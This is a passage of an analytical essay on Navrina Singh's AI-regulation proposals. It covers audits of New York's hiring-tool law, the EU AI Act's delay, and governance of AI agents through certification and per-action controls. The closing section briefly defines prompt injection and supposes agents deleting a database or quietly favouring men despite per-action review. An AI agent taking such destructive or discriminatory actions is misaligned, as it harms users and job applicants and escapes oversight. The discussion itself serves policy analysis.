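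The categories also overlap. A duty to publish fairness results amounts to an internal audit, and a reporting duty that only large firms can afford works like a licence. Singh's plan is nominally about disclosure, but its effect would depend on how much compliance costs. She did ask standard-setters to consider smaller firms.

Guha and colleagues advise against a single AI regulator. At least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI, and Congress would have to divide the work between them and the new agency. The new agency might also take scarce technical staff from the others while having less expertise in employment or medical devices. This is a strong objection to letting it regulate the hotel chain, since employment regulators know more about hiring. The objection is weaker for foundation models, which a single company may supply to hospitals, banks and employers at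 once. Singh bases her case for a central regulator mostly on these models.

### New York's hiring law as a trial

New York City has tried a narrow version of mandatory disclosure, Local Law 144. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner whose department enforces the law, told a city council committee that an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main result is the impact ratio, which was 0.70 for the hotel chain's first model. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could publish that result and keep using the model, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Singh also wanted firms to report before anyone set a minimum score.

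In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 Cornell University students looked for these disclosures in October and November 2023, acting as job seekers and searching for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit report. Most of the employers were chosen because they hire Cornell graduates, so the numbers may not hold for lower-paid work. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

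The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may use no such tool, and others may have decided the law doesn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The hotel chain could keep its model and avoid the audit by showing recruiters every résumé and telling them to give the score no more weight than experience. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can count the firms that comply but not the ones that don't.

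The published reports look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the usual rule of thumb in American employment law. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall short of 0.8, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. These clients had a reason not to post, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a bad ratio could become evidence in an expensive discrimination case. Singh hopes that reporting will produce benchmarks, but a benchmark drawn from such reports would mainly describe the firms with good results.

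In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The 116 audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't measure evasion. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.80. If another 20 rejected applicants didn't state their sex and all of them were women, the women's true rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8.

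The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The details come from *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing for employers by the law firm DLA Piper. The city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but three-quarters of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached it. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

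Singh's plan could avoid some of these faults. She imagined a report card for every AI system, which would leave firms less room to argue that theirs aren't covered. But she didn't propose a public archive or routine inspections, and New York's experience suggests that a reporting law without them will miss many firms and make the rest look better than they are. Her proposed agency might have provided both, though a well-funded existing regulator could do the same for hiring.

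### Credo AI's interest in the rules

Singh asked Congress to make reporting compulsory and, in the same part of her statement, promoted her company's AI Trust Reports, which describe a product's risks, controls and compliance. She called them "critical" for generative AI start-ups and linked to Credo AI's page about them. If Congress had followed her advice, many more firms would have needed documents like these. Spending on governance software would presumably also have counted towards the safety percentage she wanted companies to publish.

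Singh argues that companies need the guidance. She wrote that a federal taxonomy would give developers "consistent and clear guidance" and that standards would take some of the guesswork out of compliance. This is plausible, because a start-up that sells to twenty banks may have to answer twenty questionnaires about its model, and one accepted report could be cheaper. It is less clear that firms want compulsory reporting, and Credo AI's customers are too skewed a sample to settle the question.

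Guha and colleagues warn that companies sometimes support regulation because few firms can comply with it. Singh's proposals don't fit that pattern closely. She introduced herself as Credo AI's chief executive in her opening lines and offered Trust Reports as "one mechanism" among others. Her commercial interest is still a reason to check her claims against outside evidence, and to ask that any reporting law accept free templates and reports from rival vendors.

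### Her seat on the advisory committee

Singh was a member of the National AI Advisory Committee when she sent her proposals to the Senate in 2023. She did not mention her membership in her statement, and the committee had not adopted all of her proposals. She was one of its 27 original members, whom the Secretary of Commerce appointed in April 2022 to unpaid three-year terms. She served in its working groups on trustworthy AI and international cooperation.

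The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee published its first-year report in May 2023, with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions. The first action was to support wider use of the NIST AI RMF. The committee asked the President for an executive order telling at least three agencies to try the framework and report within a year on what they learned. It also suggested that the government's budget office guide agencies to buy from contractors that had adopted this framework or a similar one, and it recommended promoting the framework abroad. Both of Singh's working groups therefore dealt with the framework, but the groups drafted collectively and the whole committee adopted the text by consensus. The committee also warned that the report may not represent any one member's complete opinion.

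The committee was more cautious than Singh about creating a regulator. It recommended a chief responsible AI officer to coordinate federal agencies, and a council of senior officials that the Vice President might lead and that would leave the agencies to do their own work. Six months later, Singh gave her own position when she asked for an agency with power to regulate foundation models.

The purchasing recommendation could also have benefited Credo AI, whose software helps firms follow the framework. Committee members had to recuse themselves from matters in which they had a financial interest, unless an exception or waiver applied. The recommendation alone doesn't show that Singh broke this rule. Other members also worked for companies with a stake in AI policy, including Amazon and Nvidia.

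President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the budget office to set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, drawing partly on the NIST AI RMF, but it didn't create the three-agency pilot. The order is consistent with the committee's advice but doesn't prove that the committee influenced it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The framework remained in place because NIST had produced it under a mandate from Congress.

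The committee's May 2024 findings on AI safety list Singh as a member but not as a contributor, so they are poor evidence of her own views. In January 2025 the committee issued ten priorities, also as a collective document. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, a web page updated on 22 July 2026, lists no scheduled meetings and directs readers to email for a list of current members. According to the page, the committee is still open to nominations, and members may also advise on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Singh's original term would have ended in spring 2025, and there is no public evidence that the government reappointed her.

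## Her case on the EU AI Act, standards and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Congress had not acted on Singh's Senate proposals when the European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act makes companies test, document and monitor some AI systems, which is much of what she had wanted American law to require.

The Act sorts AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. They include AI used as a safety part in products such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Companies that offer chatbots or deepfakes mostly have to tell people they are dealing with AI, and most other systems face almost no requirements. Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

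The Act divides the work for a high-risk system between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Suppose the hotel chain opens a hotel in Lisbon and buys a résumé screener from a software company.

| | Software company (provider) | Hotel chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the training data for bias, writes technical documentation and assesses its own compliance | Names a trained person to oversee the system |
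| During use | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, keeps the logs for at least six months and tells applicants about the system |

If the chain builds its own screener, it has both sets of duties. The Act doesn't require an outside body to approve a hiring tool, so the provider can judge its own work until a regulator asks to see the documents.

### What Singh has said about the Act

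Singh has said little about the Act under her own name. In a March 2024 Credo AI press release, she said that any company doing business in the EU would have to comply, which overstates the law's reach. Credo AI explains more accurately in its own guide that the Act covers firms that place an AI system on the EU market or whose systems' output is used in the EU. An American company that exports shoes to the EU but uses AI only to plan shifts in Ohio has no duties under the Act.

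Her fullest comments come from Pioneers of AI's *How to make AI more responsible*, a podcast episode from 27 November 2024. She gave the European Commission "kudos" for consulting widely and praised the EU AI Act for addressing both risk and human rights. She was less precise about the details. She distinguished "developers" from "providers", although under the Act the developer is normally the provider and the other main role is the deployer. She also called facial recognition in public spaces high-risk, when the Act bans police from using it there in real time except in narrow cases. These conversational slips don't undermine her main point that oversight should last for a system's whole life and leave governance artifacts that someone else can check.

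By January 2026 she sounded less keen on broad rules. In *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026*, Singh (2026) criticised the "peanut butter approach" of spreading identical requirements over all AI, and warned against "ill-fitting horizontal requirements". She didn't name the Act, and the first criticism doesn't really fit it, because the Act requires far more of a résumé screener than of a spam filter. The second fits better, because the Act is a horizontal law that applies largely the same duties to a hiring tool and an exam marker. But she also accepted common principles such as transparency, as long as each sector has its own way of applying them, so the article is at most an indirect criticism of the Act.

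### How standards make a duty testable

The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and the provider to look for likely biases in the training data. An engineer can't run a test for "appropriate", but a technical standard can break the duty into steps by specifying, for example, which groups to compare, how many cases to use, what to record and when to repeat the test. An assessor can then check whether the provider took each step.

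ISO/IEC 42001 does this for a whole organisation. Auditors check for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. On the podcast, Singh gave a chief ethics officer as an example of what the standard requires, though firms can choose their own job titles. The certificate covers the management system, so the hotel chain could be certified even if its screener passed women at 70% of the rate for men.

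Harmonised standards are closer to the Act's own wording and carry legal weight. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider following it meets the duties the standard covers. Following ISO/IEC 42001 alone doesn't give a provider this presumption. Providers may prove compliance another way, but then they have to work out for themselves what the law means by "appropriate".

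Even a good standard may not set a passing score. Singh said on the podcast that facial recognition has no common definition of fairness, and mentioned a paper with 21 definitions. A standards committee can specify how to calculate each of them, but choosing between them is the same political problem she left open in her 2022 testimony. It remains political even if a committee of engineers makes the choice.

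### Why the EU postponed its own rules

Singh told the podcast that the European standards would arrive at the end of 2025. CEN and CENELEC had already missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025, and the standards weren't ready by the end of the year either. Their first draft for public comment, on quality management, came out in October 2025. In November the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems, because companies couldn't prepare properly without standards and several member states hadn't named the authorities that would enforce the law.

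The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses such as hiring would have begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

Some people close to the law had expected trouble. In IAPP's *Developers prepare for uncertainty, look to prior regulations*, Ronan Davy, a lawyer at Anthropic, predicted a period of ambiguity while standards and case law developed. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, says in GZERO's *Europe's AI Act* that "we wanted to be first with a flashy AI law," but he also insists that its drafters designed it to evolve.

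The delay partly supports Singh's 2022 complaint about missing benchmarks, since the EU wrote the duty and then found that companies had no agreed way to show they had met it. It gives weaker support to her remedy, compulsory reporting, because reporting depends on shared measurements, which Europe lacked. The EU could perhaps have kept a simple duty to test and record results while postponing the rest. Postponing the high-risk duties together also delayed the collection of results that would help someone set a sensible threshold.

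The Omnibus also resembles the "adaptive policymaking" Singh recommended on the podcast, in which regulators release an imperfect rule, watch how it works in a sandbox and revise it, as engineers do with software. The EU did revise an imperfect rule, but before any company had to follow the high-risk duties. Lawmakers therefore learned how hard it was to prepare for the duties, but not whether they protect people.

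Singh doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the delay. On its website, Credo AI promotes a playbook that explains every change in the Omnibus, but it is guidance for customers and doesn't show whether she thought the EU was right to wait.

### Governance without regulation

Singh made her competitiveness argument most sharply in September 2025, when she warned in Axios' *Credo AI CEO says U.S. needs safety standards to win AI race* that America would lose to China if businesses and consumers didn't trust the American approach to safety. If people discuss AI innovation without discussing governance and trust, she said, "we should really count ourselves out". She called President Trump's July AI action plan a good start, but said the industry should invest more in assessing risk.

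She also told Axios that stronger governance isn't the same as more regulation. By governance she meant understanding risk and keeping to a company's policies and standards. The distinction is sound, since the hotel chain can test its screener every month without a legal requirement, and a law can require paperwork that doesn't improve governance. But it doesn't address firms that would rather not test, and Singh herself had said on the podcast ten months earlier that "voluntary commitments don't work".

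This is in tension with her 2023 statement to the Senate, which asked for a federal regulator with power over foundation models. Singh has not publicly withdrawn that request, and in her Davos article she still wanted "strong regulatory guardrails" to protect children. The distinction was not new in 2025 either. She had already said on the podcast that companies should govern AI to gain an advantage, not to tick a regulator's box. But her emphasis changed. In 2023 she was answering senators who had asked what to regulate, and by 2025 the administration was looking for rules to remove. An argument about winning was more likely to persuade it than an argument for a new agency, and also suited her company, which sells governance to firms whether or not the law requires it.

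She praised the action plan, which supported sandboxes and better AI evaluations, both of which she had called for. But the plan also directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST AI RMF. That was a significant part of the plan for someone who had built her 2022 testimony around fairness between groups, and Axios' brief report includes no comment from her about it.

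### Whether standards help a country compete

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposing case to a House subcommittee the same week. Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, argued that European-style rules treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent" and burden them with compliance work, which drives away investment and helps China. He worried most about the American states, which had more than 1,000 AI bills pending. A company selling nationwide might face dozens of definitions of "high risk", and one large state could in effect set the rule for everyone.

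His strongest point is about small firms. Much compliance work costs about the same whatever a firm's size. If documenting a résumé screener costs $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a start-up earning $2 million and 0.01% for a company earning $2 billion. *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study of the EU's rules, supports part of his point. It found that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to a use case and how to show compliance with several laws at once.

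Thierer's claim that regulation "devastated the European digital economy" goes much further. He supports it with two *Wall Street Journal* articles, and he credits America's lead to the light rules Congress chose in the 1990s. But the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. The AI Act can't explain much of the gap either, because Europe had fallen behind long before the Act existed, and the Act's high-risk duties still hadn't begun. Thierer also cited Colorado's AI law as a warning. The state did replace the law in 2026, but before it took effect, so nobody ever measured what it cost.

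Singh's causal claim has more steps, and each needs evidence. Buyers must be holding back because they distrust AI, safety standards must reassure them, and the extra sales must go to American firms. The first step has some anecdotal support. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) quotes Rune Kvist, who runs an AI insurance start-up, as saying that when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot launched, customers were "wary of adopting it" because of intellectual-property risks. Kvist wasn't there, and he sells a remedy for such worries, but the story is believable.

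The last step of Singh's argument is the weakest, because anyone can download the NIST AI RMF, and a Chinese developer can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate just as an American one can. If standards do persuade buyers, they may enlarge the market without changing who wins it. The argument works better for a single company, which can take a sale from a rival that can't answer a bank's questions about bias.

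Singh and Thierer agree on more policy than their language suggests. Thierer also wants NIST to set consistent standards, would give it more authority and money to oversee frontier models, and is open to new federal transparency requirements. They disagree about checks before deployment. Singh wanted Congress to require an algorithmic impact assessment for every system, while Thierer calls such assessments and AI audits "cumbersome and confusing" and would stop states from requiring them. He would rather punish harmful uses under existing law. For the hotel chain, that would mean waiting for rejected applicants to sue over a pattern none of them can see, which is a good reason to prefer Singh's approach for hiring.

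Researchers could get better evidence after December 2027 by comparing European start-ups that make hiring software, which the Act covers, with similar start-ups whose products it doesn't cover. They could track both groups' sales, investment and failures, starting before the deadline. The hiring firms should fall behind if Thierer is right, and nervous customers should start buying from them if Singh is right.

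### Agents and the limits of a certificate

An AI agent pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps, such as running code or sending messages, with little supervision. At the 2022 hearing, Bill Foster doubted that anyone could explain what such systems might do. In her Davos article, Singh proposed that organisations record how agents reach decisions, build in circuit breakers for groups of agents, and give every agent a named human owner.

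That July, Singh (2026) went further in *The Agentic Trust Moment*, writing that policies, evaluations, dashboards and review boards are still right for AI models and applications but "just do not work for agents". Because an agent acts, she argued, the rules have to apply at the moment it acts, "not in a report written afterward". The claim is striking because reports had been central to her advice to Congress and to her company's product.

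Two months later Credo AI nevertheless added AIUC-1, a standard that relies on periodic tests. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up Kvist co-founded, which also sells insurance against harm done by agents. Goldman reports that the standard draws on the NIST AI RMF, the EU AI Act and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and that a partner at the law firm Orrick helped create it.

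Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes its requirements. He works for Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC accredited. The standard has six areas:

- data and privacy, including safeguards against leaks;
- security, including resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads;
- safety, including human review of harmful output;
- reliability, including tests for invented facts and for tools the agent had no permission to use;
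- accountability, including a named owner and a plan for failures;
- society, meaning guardrails against uses such as cyberattacks.

AIUC first looks for gaps in a firm's controls and helps close them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it fails, and an auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the firm then faces adversarial testing every quarter and a review of its controls every year.

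Credo AI said it added AIUC-1 to turn independent assurance into "continuous governance". This presumably means that customers keep their evidence up to date on Credo AI's platform between audits. AIUC and its auditors still provide the tests and the certificate.

Their independence is open to question. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The firm seeking a certificate pays for it and picks the auditor. It also decides which agent to submit, because the standard doesn't define "agent". He compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took money from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This gives them a real incentive to prevent failures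 that would lead a customer to make a claim, such as a data leak, but it does little for a job applicant who never learns that an agent rejected her unfairly.

Quarterly testing can find a missing safeguard, or a known attack that works every time, but it is poor at finding rare faults. Suppose an agent makes a serious error at random in one action out of 10,000. A test of 500 actions has about a 5% chance of catching it. If the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, the error will happen about nine times before the next quarterly test. Suppliers also update their models and agents gain permissions, so the system an auditor assessed six months ago may not be the one running today, as ISACA's *The EU AI Act Has Teeth* notes.

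Singh's answer is to check each action. Credo AI's *Agent Governor* describes a product that turns a company's policy into code inside the agent's harness, the software that controls which tools and data the agent can reach. Before the agent acts, the code allows the action, blocks it, adds guidance or sends it to a person. The research preview worked only with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It came with ready-made policies, but customers couldn't yet write their own.

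This would stop some harm that a quarterly test can't, such as an agent deleting a database between tests. But the rules have to detect the dangerous action, and people have to keep up with the actions referred to them. Singh cites a forecast that the average large enterprise will run more than 150,000 agents by 2028. If each used a tool 100 times a day and the rules sent one use in 1,000 to a person, staff would have 15,000 decisions to make a day. The records also come from the company's own system, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that policies and activity logs are necessary for governing agents but fall short of independent verification.

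*The AI Trust Summit 2026*, Credo AI's announcement of its 22 October event in New York, calls governance "the only path" to trusting agents. No public account of Singh's own remarks at the summit appears to exist.

Her July article also goes too far in dismissing reports. If the hotel chain replaced its screener with an agent that reads résumés and sends rejections, a rule could make the agent wait for a recruiter's approval each time. Every rejection might look reasonable to the recruiter, and the agent could favour men as strongly as the chain's first model did without any single action breaking the rule. The chain would find the gap between men and women only by adding up the results afterwards, which Singh had told Congress in 2022 that companies should do.
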